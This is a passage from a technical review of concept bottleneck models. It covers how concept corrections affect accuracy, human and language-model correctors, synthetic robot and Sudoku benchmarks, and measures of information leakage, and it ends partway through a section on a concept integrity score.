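| Small increase, matched concepts | 87.1% | 83.2% |
| Small increase, shuffled concepts | 81.1% | 53.5% |
| Increase four times as large, matched concepts | 77.3% | 71.7% |
| All scores replaced by 0 or 1 | 49.4% | 58.6% |

On CUB, the shuffled edits lowered accuracy by 23 points, so it clearly matters which scores go up. On ImageNet, a set of everyday photographs for which the model had 4,751 concepts, they lowered it by less than one point. Shi and colleagues also found that the small matched edit corrected 61 per cent of the wrong labels on CUB and made 10 per cent of the right ones wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 41 and 3 per cent.

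The last row of the table is the closest to a standard full intervention, and its result is much worse than making no edit. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the detector, which misses concepts that are present, and partly to the loss of the scores' magnitudes. The model evidently relies on how large a score is, but the labels record only whether a concept is present.

The gain from the matched edits is also weaker evidence than it appears. To label the training images, Shi and colleagues queried the detector only about concepts listed for each image's own class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the edits contain information about the correct class. Another of their experiments suggests that this information can raise accuracy. Deleting the scores of all concepts that the detector had not been queried about raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.9 to 86.5 per cent, nearly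 as much as the matched edits did, without correcting any individual concept. The shuffled control can't show whether the gain comes from class information or from corrected concepts, because shuffling destroys both the class information and the meaning of the concepts.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests interventions on a model that classifies an image from a caption. The test openly uses the correct answer by adding the true class's top-ranked concept to the caption. Accuracy on the 20 most often misclassified classes rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset. This shows that the classifier uses the added words, but a user who could choose that concept would already know the label.

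### When people make the corrections

Real users overlook errors, introduce new ones and are often unsure. Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people to describe two bird photographs each. For each of the 28 concept groups, participants estimated the probability of every option, which produced 4,984 sets of answers. They tended to set small probabilities too low and large ones too high, often rounding to 0 or 100. Collins and colleagues judged the answers against each species' typical attributes, so some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of unusual birds.

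They then entered the answers into concept embedding models. Some answers corrected a wrong label, but others made a correct label wrong. This happened even when a program with access to the results chose which concept to correct next. The original CUB annotations gave similar evidence, since corrections based on species averages worked markedly better than those based on one annotator's view of one photograph. Curves drawn with class-level labels therefore overstate what a person correcting the concepts could achieve.

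The participants in that study never saw the model's output. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested how people work with a model in two experiments with 705 participants in total. Some tasks were to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones, and others were to tell apart two species of sparrow. Each model used six concepts. Participants classified ten items, eight of which the model got right, and received either no help, the model's label, the label with its concepts, or concepts that they could also change. For the sparrows, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand.

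| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts that participants changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct concepts that participants changed | 9% | 5% |
| Participants who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |
| Participants' accuracy with no help | 76% | 73% |
| With the model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| With label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| With label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

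An oracle would change every wrong concept and no correct one. At the rates in the table, people's changes fix more errors than they introduce only if the model gets more than about 13 per cent of the sparrow concepts wrong, or 29 per cent of the email concepts. People may have changed some concepts just to see how the label would change, which is a legitimate use of the model but not a correction.

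Being able to edit concepts added little on average. On the sparrow task, participants were right in 88 per cent of cases where they changed a concept and 79 per cent where they changed none. Excluding people who never made a change raised the editing group's accuracy to 86 per cent, significantly above that of the group that saw only labels. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion made no comparable difference on the email task. The email concepts, such as "time pressure", are also more open to interpretation.

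An earlier study by Furby and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested lay people and dermatology experts. Both groups intervened less often over time. Furby and colleagues think participants were learning how the model behaved, but they can't rule out that the novelty wore off. Bogani and colleagues point out that the lay study had only 13 people per condition and used a blackjack task in which participants set yes-or-no concepts with sliders.

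These experiments measure the person's final answer, whereas an oracle curve measures the model's. A model that responds perfectly to corrections can still be little help to someone who doesn't notice which concepts are wrong.

### Why the curve does not test the concept predictor

Correcting a concept replaces the concept predictor's score, so the evidence behind that score no longer affects the result. Once every concept has its true value, the label is h(c) and does not depend on the photograph. Replacing the concept predictor with one that guesses beak shape from the background would therefore not change the accuracy at this end of the curve. If the guesses were poor, the curve would start lower and the accuracy gain would be larger.

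The intermediate points on the intervention curve don't show which parts of the image the concept predictor used either. Suppose one concept predictor uses the wing to predict its colour, another infers that colour from the shape of the head, and both produce the same scores on the test photographs. Their intervention curves will be identical, since the label predictor receives the same numbers at every step. A good curve supports the claim that the label depends on the concept values, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at those values before anyone corrected them.

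Skirzyński and colleagues count editing the input as a second kind of intervention, as when a user digitally enhances faint dots in a skin image until the model detects them. This would involve the concept predictor, whereas the standard curve leaves the image unchanged. Margeloiu and colleagues found reason to doubt that models predict concepts from the right parts of the image, even when the models are trained independently, which makes them respond best to corrections. Their heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, although they caution that the heatmap methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

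## Interventions where the true rule is known: synthetic benchmarks

When corrections fail to improve a model on real data, the concept labels may be wrong, the list may lack an important concept, or the label predictor may have learned a poor rule. Experiments on CUB or the knee X-rays can rarely separate these causes, because nobody knows exactly how the class labels depend on the listed concepts. In a synthetic dataset, the experimenter writes the rule that maps concepts to class labels, and a program generates inputs that obey it. The experimenter can then delete one concept or corrupt its labels, retrain the model and attribute any change in the results to that alteration.

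In 2023, Shin and colleagues used synthetic data to study the order in which concepts are corrected. They varied the noise in the inputs, hid concepts that the label depended on, and let concept values vary at random. The best criterion for choosing which concept to correct next changed with the properties of the data. Skirzyński and colleagues built two benchmarks for different uses of a CBM. In the robot task, a person corrects concepts to reach a better decision. In the Sudoku task, the model handles routine cases alone and passes the rest to a person.

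### The robot task and its rule

Each input is a drawing of a robot, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and the model must decide whether the robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The rule gives every robot a score, in which each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if it doesn't:

score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

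The probability that the robot is a Glorp is a logistic function of 4.2 times the score. This S-shaped curve rises from 0 to 100 per cent and passes 50 per cent at a score of zero. A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, a round head and none of the other features has a score of 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is a Glorp with a probability above 99 per cent. If the same robot had knees, its score would be −1.5 and it would almost certainly be a Drent.

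The knees matter in most of the results below because the drawings are so small that the concept predictor recognises knees no better than chance.

The true rule for the robots depends partly on elbows, but Skirzyński and colleagues left elbows off the concept list, so nobody can correct that feature. A model that knew every feature would be right 99 per cent of the time. If the features are independent and each is present in half the robots, a model that knew every feature except elbows could be right about 93 per cent of the time, which is the most that corrections can realistically achieve.

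Skirzyński and colleagues trained models on two hand-made concept lists. The first has seven true concepts, taken directly from the rule, and records the feet as pointy or flat. The second has 12 concepts, which they call "discovered", and is meant to resemble what annotators would list after seeing a limited sample. The training drawings contain only six of the ten foot shapes, so this list has a separate concept for each of those six and none for pointy feet in general. The test drawings contain all ten shapes in equal numbers, so 40 per cent of the test robots have feet that the discovered concepts can't describe.

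### Gain over a black-box model

An intervention curve compares a model with its own uncorrected version. A developer also needs to know whether the corrected model beats the obvious alternative, an ordinary network trained to predict the label directly from the image. Skirzyński and colleagues measure this as

Gain = accuracy of the CBM after interventions − accuracy of the black-box model

A model can improve a great deal when someone corrects it and still have a negative Gain.

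Their program intervenes on a robot only if, for some set of concepts within the budget, it estimates that a person's answers would have more than a 20 per cent chance of changing the predicted label. It uses the model's own concept scores as the probabilities of those answers. If the label would change only when knees are present, a knee score of 0.5 triggers an intervention and a score of 0.1 doesn't. A confidently wrong score can therefore go uncorrected, even when the budget covers all concepts.

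The table gives task accuracy with perfectly accurate corrections, averaged over ten training runs. The black-box network reached 88 per cent.

| Model | True concepts: none corrected | Up to one | All | Discovered concepts: none corrected | Up to one | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
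| Probabilistic CBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based CBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 72.5% | 84.3% |

With the true concepts, the plain CBM is less accurate than the black box before any intervention, but interventions raise it to about four points above. One correction per robot achieves nearly all of this gain, mostly by correcting the knees concept. With the discovered concepts, the plain CBM stays about two points below the black box even when every concept is correct.

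Robots with unseen foot shapes, which the discovered concepts can't describe, account for about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between the two corrected models. After full correction, the model with discovered concepts was right on 77 per cent of these robots and 92 per cent of the others. With the true concepts, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent. On a real dataset, an evaluator would see the shortfall but not its cause.

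### Why the other architectures did not recover the missing concept

The other three architectures pass the label predictor information from the image beyond the listed concepts, so they could in principle have recovered the missing foot shape. None of them beat the black box when they used the discovered concepts, and Skirzyński and colleagues found a different reason for each.

The concept embedding model encodes the missing concept but barely uses it. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe on the vectors of robots with unseen feet, and it distinguished pointy from flat feet with at least 99 per cent accuracy. When they trained the probe on robots with familiar feet instead, its accuracy on the unseen ones ranged from 30 to 90 per cent across four training runs. A predictor trained on familiar feet therefore couldn't reliably use this information.

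The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. During an intervention, it replaces the vector computed from the image with a stored one for "present" or "absent". It learns the stored vectors by matching them to its concept predictor. If the predictor can't recognise a concept, such as knees, the two stored vectors for that concept end up nearly identical. Correcting the concept then discards information the model got from the image and adds almost none.

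This failure was starker under a second labelling rule, in which only robots with an open mouth, flat feet and knees are Drents, and the other 87.5 per cent are Glorps. The probabilistic CBM predicted "Glorp" for every robot, so its accuracy was 87.5 per cent, and giving it the true value of one concept per robot did not change that. The plain CBM started lower, at 83.9 per cent, but reached 95.2 per cent with one concept corrected and 97.3 per cent with all of them corrected. If Drents were patients with a rare disease, the probabilistic model would have scored higher on task accuracy before any correction, but a doctor using it would have had almost no way to identify them.

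The energy-based CBM uses one encoding of the image to predict both the concepts and the label. Before an intervention, it predicts the label from that encoding; afterwards, it uses the concept values. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it on the discovered concepts without the concept part of its loss, its label accuracy before intervention rose by eight points. Learning an incomplete set of concepts had made the encoding less useful for predicting the label.

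These results bear on a dispute about whether models should carry information beyond their concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model that strictly excludes other information will lose accuracy. He thinks some leakage is benign, provided that training also minimises the label error that remains when every concept has its true value. The robot results partly support him. With the discovered concepts, the concept embedding model was eight points more accurate than the plain CBM before corrections and about two points more accurate after all of them. But it gained little from the corrections, and a person using it would have done no better than the black box.

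Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, identify a further problem. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = expected label loss after correcting S − expected label loss before

and call the intervention harmful if the result is positive. They treat harm from correcting some concepts separately from harm after correcting all, because people rarely check a whole list. The energy-based robot model illustrates the difference. With the true concepts, its accuracy fell from 87.3 to 85.0 per cent after one correction and rose to 91.0 per cent after all of them.

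Extra information can cause this kind of harm even when the correction is accurate. Suppose a model has an unnamed side channel that signals when the foot concept is probably wrong, and its label predictor has learned to reverse the foot concept whenever the signal is on. Without intervention, the model gets the label right. If a person corrects the foot concept, the signal stays on and the predictor reverses the correct value. Verghese and colleagues prove that such interactions can cause arbitrarily large harm in models arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions proposed for benign leakage. In their experiments, harm tended to be greater when the concept list was less complete. Training for the fully corrected case, as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, reduced harm at the end of the intervention curve but not reliably at earlier points. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty for any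 step on the curve that increases the loss.

### An expert and a language model with the same average accuracy

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested fallible corrections. A simulated expert gave the right answer for each concept 80 per cent of the time. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, answered the same questions from a larger drawing of each robot and was also right about 80 per cent of the time. The plain CBM achieved 42 per cent of the improvement from perfect corrections when given the expert's answers, but 11 per cent when given the language model's.

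The language model's mistakes were concentrated on the knees, where it was right only half the time. Knees were also the concept that most often needed correction. To confirm the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers for that concept alone. The table shows the result for the true concepts, with at most one correction per robot:

| Source of the answers | Task accuracy |
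|---|---|
| No corrections | 84.5% |
| Expert | 88.6% |
| Language model | 83.9% |
| Language model, with the expert's answers on knees | 88.5% |
| Expert, with the language model's answers on knees | 84.0% |

Swapping any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. Accuracy averaged over concepts can therefore be a misleading measure of the person or program making corrections, as it can of the concept predictor. The relevant measure is the corrector's accuracy on the concepts that the model gets wrong.

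Accuracy fell when the expert gave more answers, from 88.6 per cent with at most one correction to 86.0 per cent with all of them, probably because the later corrections overwrote scores that were more reliable than the expert's answers.

### A constraint that removes the benefit of corrections

Developers sometimes restrict the sign of a weight to match what they know about a field, for example so that a symptom can't count against a disease. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a plausible but mistaken restriction by requiring the weight from knees to "Glorp" to be zero or more. The true weight is negative, so training set it to zero.

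Training accuracy fell only from 93.0 to 91.5 per cent. On the test robots, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one before any intervention, because it no longer used a concept that its concept predictor was guessing. But this also meant that supplying the concept's true value had no effect. Correcting every concept raised the restricted model's accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight for the unrestricted model, which ended up ahead. A developer who compared the two models only on task accuracy before intervention would have chosen the restricted one.

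Other researchers can set up similar tests with the accompanying Python package, *Concept Benchmark*, available on PyPI. Its settings include the weights of the labelling rule, the share of missing concept labels, sign constraints and the source of the corrections.

### Sudoku and WorkSaved

The Sudoku task is to decide whether a completed 9 × 9 board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts indicates whether one row, column or 3 × 3 block contains every digit exactly once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Skirzyński and colleagues generated 1,000 boards, half of them valid, each in a different handwriting.

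Skirzyński and colleagues let the model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, which they set on held-out boards so that 99 per cent of its answers would be right. The model defers the remaining boards to a person, who checks individual concepts, such as "row 5 is valid", until the model can answer or the budget for checks runs out. This approach comes from Joren, Marx and Ustun's *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (2024) and gives priority to concepts that are uncertain, have a large effect on the label and take little effort to check.

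Coverage is the share of boards that the model ends up labelling. Because checking takes effort, Skirzyński and colleagues subtract it:

WorkSaved = coverage − share of all concepts that a person verified

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 boards without help. A person then checks three concepts on each of the other 20, which allows the model to label four more, so coverage is 84 per cent. The person has checked 60 of the 2,700 concepts, or 2.2 per cent. Subtracting this from coverage gives a WorkSaved of 81.8 per cent.

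The table shows the plain CBM's results on clear images, with 50 pixels per cell, and on blurred ones, with 10:

| Concepts checked per deferred board | Coverage, clear | WorkSaved, clear | Coverage, blurred | WorkSaved, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| Up to 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| Up to 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

Checking every concept on the clear boards raised coverage but saved less work than checking none, because of errors in the label predictor. Even with all 27 concepts set to their true values, about 42 per cent of the deferred boards stayed deferred, because the label predictor gave boards with two broken constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, when the true probability is zero.

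Because the rule is known, a developer could write it into the model instead of training a label predictor. When Skirzyński and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the training labels, the model with the built-in rule lost no accuracy, while the one with a learned label predictor lost about five points and the black-box model lost about twenty.

Blurring lowered concept accuracy only from 97.5 to 92.3 per cent, but it raised the share of boards with at least one wrong concept from 25 to 59 per cent. One wrong concept is enough to make a valid board look invalid, so small detection errors create a lot of work.

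The black-box network labelled only 2.6 per cent of the clear boards at the required accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the CBM's task is easier because it learns the constraints and the rule separately. The CBM's design also specifies which cells form each row, column and block, whereas the black box had to learn this from 600 training boards, so the concepts may not fully explain the CBM's advantage. Skirzyński and colleagues expect their automation results to apply to tasks with the same structure, such as checking documents in which many conditions must all hold.

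### Replacing scores with the model's own answers

Many developers automate the writing and labelling of concepts because doing it by hand is expensive. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three automated lists on the robots. In the first, CLIP labelled discovered concepts. In the second, a language model wrote the concepts. The third consisted of single words ranked by CLIP. They used a label-free CBM for these lists instead of the plain one. Setting every concept to its true value lowered the model's accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent on the first list, from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent on the second and from 74.2 to 68.4 per cent on the third.

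To find out why, they ran the control with rounded scores, entering the model's own "present" or "absent" predictions as if a person had supplied them. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse. In the label-free CBM, however, it replaced each graded score with a fixed low or high value, set by the percentile rule that Koh and colleagues had used for logits.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on only the robots that received an intervention. The first two columns of figures are for the plain CBM on the hand-made lists and the label-free CBM on the automated ones.

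| Concept list | CBM, own answers | CBM, true values | Concept embedding model, own answers | Concept embedding model, true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.0 | +25.4 | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| Discovered | 0.0 | +27.7 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 | −5.1 | −3.7 |
| Words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −4.1 |

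On the automated lists, replacing the models' exact concept scores with their own answers reduced accuracy about as much as replacing them with the true answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models rely on leakage in the exact scores, which any intervention erases.

The control supports this explanation but doesn't fully establish it, because rounding also discards uncertainty about a concept, such as the difference between a probable beak and a certain one, and the label predictor may handle extreme inputs badly whatever they mean. A loss from using the model's own rounded answers isn't enough to indicate a problem. The concept embedding model lost 16 to 18 points this way on the hand-made lists, but the true values more than made up for the loss. On the automated lists, the true values added little or nothing, which suggests that the label predictor had not learned to use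 what the concept names mean.

Robots and Sudoku boards are much simpler than real tasks, and Skirzyński and colleagues warn that their accuracy figures may be too optimistic for real data. They expect a finding to transfer only where the real task shares the mechanism behind it. For automated concepts, they looked for the same pattern in two real datasets:

| Dataset and concepts | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
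|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, labelled by clinicians | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| CUB, labelled by crowdworkers | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| CUB, label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

On Derm7pt, a set of skin images, correcting just two concepts lowered the label-free model's accuracy to 60.0 per cent. The CUB figures come from a single training run on 25 species, and the "true" concept values are crowdworkers' noisy labels for individual images. Correcting concepts with these labels still raised the accuracy of the model trained on them by 31 points, but lowered the label-free model's by 40.

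## Measuring information that the concepts do not express

Suppose every bird of species A and species B has a red wing. A model gives "red wing" a score of 0.6 for every A and 0.9 for every B. Both scores mean "present", so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The true value of the concept is the same for both species, so it can't separate them. But a label predictor that computes 10 × score − 7.5 gets −1.5 for every A and 1.5 for every B, so it can always identify the species correctly. The explanation "red wing: present" is true, but the label depends on the difference between two scores that a user would read the same way.

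Correcting the score to its true value of 1 removes this information. Both species then have a total of 2.5, so the model classifies every bird as B. Rounding the model's own scores has the same effect, which is why Skirzyński and colleagues used rounding as a control in their robot experiments.

Joint training can produce such a gap between species because the label loss falls as their scores move apart. Sequential training doesn't push the scores apart, but species A may have a duller wing that the concept predictor scores lower, and the label predictor can learn to use that difference. A score of 0.6 might then accurately describe a dull red wing. Whether it counts as leakage depends on whether "red wing" is meant to include shades of red, which yes-or-no annotations don't specify.

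### The one-concept test of 2021

One way to detect leakage is to give the label predictor too few concepts for its task. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test in which a model classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, each of which identifies one digit. The true concept values determine the answer for those two digits but do not help with the other eight. If all digits are equally common, a predictor given only the true values can be right about 60 per cent of the time, so higher accuracy indicates leakage.

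Margeloiu and colleagues applied the idea to the knee X-rays in 2021. They trained models with one concept in the bottleneck, repeated this for each of the ten concepts, and compared the results with those of a label predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the error of the predicted arthritis grade (RMSE, lower is better):

| Source of the concept values | One concept, lowest to highest error | All ten concepts |
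|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent model | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

Ten true concept values predict the grade far better than one, but in the joint model one concept score is almost as useful as ten, which suggests that each score is partly a prediction of the grade. The joint model's lowest error, 0.44, came from its score for a concept whose true value gave an error of 0.80, the highest in the test. An ordinary network with no concepts had an error of 0.441 in the 2020 experiments.

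Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that the joint model has no real bottleneck, while the sequential and independent models perform much as the true concept does. But the sequential model matched the true value for one concept and beat it for the other nine, by 0.02 to 0.09. Its concept predictor was trained without the grades, so even scores learned only from concept labels can contain extra information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues also caution that the joint result depends on λ, the weight of the concept loss, which they kept at the 2020 value.

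*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends the test to the whole bottleneck. It ranks the concepts from weakest to strongest by how well their true values correlate with the label. It then compares how well the label can be predicted from learned scores and from true values, using the first concept, the first two and so on. The LEAK score averages the learned scores' advantage in the cases where they do better, and is zero if they never do.

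### Impurity and leakage scores

Later scores measure the extra information without removing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two impurity scores in 2023, both concerned with what one concept's representation reveals about other concepts. For the oracle impurity score, the evaluator trains a small network for every pair of concepts to predict the true value of concept j from the learned representation of concept i, and records its AUC. The evaluator then does the same with the true value of concept i as the input. With k concepts, the score is

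(2/k) × √(sum over all pairs of (AUC from learned representation − AUC from true value)²)

It ranges from 0 to 1. The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread across several other concepts' representations, which a pairwise comparison can miss.

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) tested both impurity scores on models that should have almost no leakage, because their two stages were trained independently and their concept scores were rounded to 0 or 1. Both impurity scores were well above zero. This may be partly because the oracle score uses squaring, which makes random errors in the AUCs add up instead of cancelling out. Squaring also means that the score rises whether a representation contains too much or too little information about another concept.

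Parisini and colleagues proposed two replacements based on mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the average reduction in uncertainty about b that comes from knowing a. The entropy H(b) is the uncertainty about b to begin with. Writing ĉ for a concept score, c for the true value and y for the label, they define

concepts-task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

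interconcept leakage of i and j = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

The first formula compares how much information the learned score and the true value each give about the label. If species A and B are equally common, H(y) is one bit. The "red wing" score gives one bit about the species and the true value gives none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. The second formula compares how much information two learned scores share with how much their true values share. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks) and stage (how far it has spread). The two are correlated, but a "grade" score that also encodes the stage would mislead a doctor who needs to assess them separately.

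A negative difference counts as zero because it indicates a poorly learned concept. The model's overall scores are averages over concepts and over pairs of concepts.

### Do leakage scores predict the response to corrections?

Parisini and colleagues tested their scores on synthetic data by comparing models that performed equally well on standard measures. Two models of rendered 3D shapes both had concept accuracy and task accuracy of 100 per cent, although the second was trained with a tenth of the first one's weight on concept errors. Correcting every concept did not reduce the first model's task accuracy but lowered the second's by 67 percentage points. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for the second model, whereas the oracle impurity score varied too much between evaluations to distinguish the two.

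They then trained 60 or 70 models on each of six datasets, varying λ and whether the label predictor received probabilities or logits. For each model, they measured the accuracy lost after full correction, relative to a label predictor trained on true concepts. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with that loss, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

| Dataset | Correlation between concepts | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Oracle impurity |
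|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical data | Lower | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Numerical data | Higher | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| Flat shapes | Lower | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Flat shapes | Higher | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3D shapes | Lower | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3D shapes | Higher | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Concepts-task leakage predicts the loss better than oracle impurity on all six datasets, but interconcept leakage does so on only three. Parisini and colleagues call the concepts-task correlation significant on every dataset, although the correlation of 0.54 has a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The models also differ in λ, which affects both leakage and the response to corrections, so the correlations don't establish that the scores could rank models trained with the same settings.

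In further experiments, leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and it sometimes increased again at very high values of λ. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, and using a linear label predictor for a task with a non-linear rule increased it in seven of nine. The latter is a drawback for developers, who usually choose a linear layer because people can read its weights.

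Skirzyński and colleagues computed the two scores for one training run of each robot model with the discovered concepts:

| Robot model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has the lowest leakage because it uses its concepts to predict the label only after an intervention. Its concept scores contain little extra information, but they also don't explain the label it predicts before an intervention. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the concept scores are the label predictor's only input.

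Concept embedding models need separate treatment because their label predictor uses vectors. Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so Parisini and colleagues could not subtract the estimate for a binary true value from the estimate for a vector. They compared vectors across models instead. Models whose vectors contained more information about the label had higher task accuracy, whatever their concept accuracy. Stronger concept training reduced leakage in the displayed probabilities but increased the information that each vector contained about other concepts, even though the true concepts in these datasets were nearly independent. Some of these models still responded perfectly to corrections, so a good intervention curve doesn't rule out leakage.

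### Information left over when all the true concepts are known

The concepts-task score examines one concept at a time. It rises if a "beak" score also encodes wing colour, even when wing colour is on the concept list. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, proposed a measure that excludes such cases by taking all the true concept values as known:

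I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the label that remains when all true concept values are known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when the concept scores are known as well. To estimate the leakage, the evaluator trains one classifier on the true values and another on both the true values and the scores, then subtracts the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. In the example of the two red-winged species, the terms are one bit and zero, so the leakage is one bit.

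Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much information leaked. The estimates mostly fell as the true leakage fell, and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be. This can happen when the classifier with more inputs overfits a small dataset and predicts new cases worse than the one with fewer inputs.

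The formula implies that this measure can't detect leakage on CUB with class-level labels. The 112 true concept values identify the species, so H(y | c) is zero before the concept scores are added, and the measured leakage can't be positive for any model. Even a model that recognised the species first and then filled in its typical attributes would get a perfect result.

Makonnen and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that rounding scores to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. Parisini and colleagues say that rounded models have no leakage by definition, but they mean models whose two stages are trained independently. A rounded score can still contain information about the species if its errors follow a pattern, for example if the model wrongly predicts a curved beak only for gulls. A label predictor trained on those scores can learn to use the pattern, whereas one trained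 on the true values does not learn it.

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) defines leakage as a label's reliance on concepts that are not relevant to it, and measures it with a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution. The paper reports that models can match the best image classifiers on common datasets using only relevant concepts that count in favour of the chosen class. The metric complements the information-based scores, which measure the information in a concept score, whether or not the label predictor uses it.

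### Accuracy at a fixed number of effective concepts

Large concept lists create another route for leakage, even if nobody has trained the concepts to mean anything. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, analysed a bottleneck whose "concepts" are random combinations of a trained network's d features. They compared the best linear label predictor on k such concepts with any linear classifier that uses the features directly. The expected squared error of the approximation is at most

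λmax × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

Here w contains the weights of the direct classifier, and λmax is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound, and 512 concepts reduce it to zero, because the label predictor can then reconstruct every feature. High task accuracy with hundreds of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts match their names.

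Srivastava and colleagues limit this effect by fixing the number of effective concepts, which are the concepts that the model uses for a decision. In a sparse linear label predictor, a concept with zero weight for a class adds nothing to that class's total, so stronger sparsity lowers the number. They compare models' accuracy at five effective concepts and also averaged over several settings. Their own model beat earlier ones by 4.27 to 51.09 per cent with five concepts, and by 0.45 to 29.78 per cent when accuracy was averaged over the settings. The smaller lead in the averaged results fits the theorem, because models with poor concepts can narrow the gap by using more of them.

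The limit restricts the number of channels but not what each one contains. The jointly trained knee models of 2021 leaked most of the grade through a single concept. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which uses a generalised version of the measure, identifies another gap, which is that leakage can enter through annotations that depend on the class. For example, Srivastava and colleagues had an object detector search each training image only for concepts listed under that image's own class. A concept that also appears in other classes' images is then labelled absent there, so the concept labels partly reveal the class.

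### The concept integrity score

Huang, Lai and Yue (2026), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, look at the layers before the concept scores. An image network contains many filters, each of which responds to some pattern. Huang and colleagues average each filter's response over the whole image and correlate it with the concept labels, which gives the filter a selectivity for every concept. They also sort the filters into 16 groups that tend to respond together. The score has two components:

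- **Group coherence** measures whether the filters in a group serve the same concept. Each group is assigned the concept for which its filters are most selective on average. If a filter has a selectivity of 0.3 for that concept and 0.5 for its own favourite, it contributes 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The component averages these ratios within each group and then over groups.
- **Concept coverage** measures whether the filters relevant to a concept are in one place. If ten filters are relevant to "red wing" and four of them are in its main group, the coverage of that concept is 0.4. The component is the average over concepts.

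The concept integrity score is the geometric mean, √(group coherence × concept coverage), so a high value on one component can't make up for a very low value on the other. On CUB, Huang and colleagues compared a plain CBM, a concept embedding model, and a CBM with an extra training term that makes filters within a group respond more alike:

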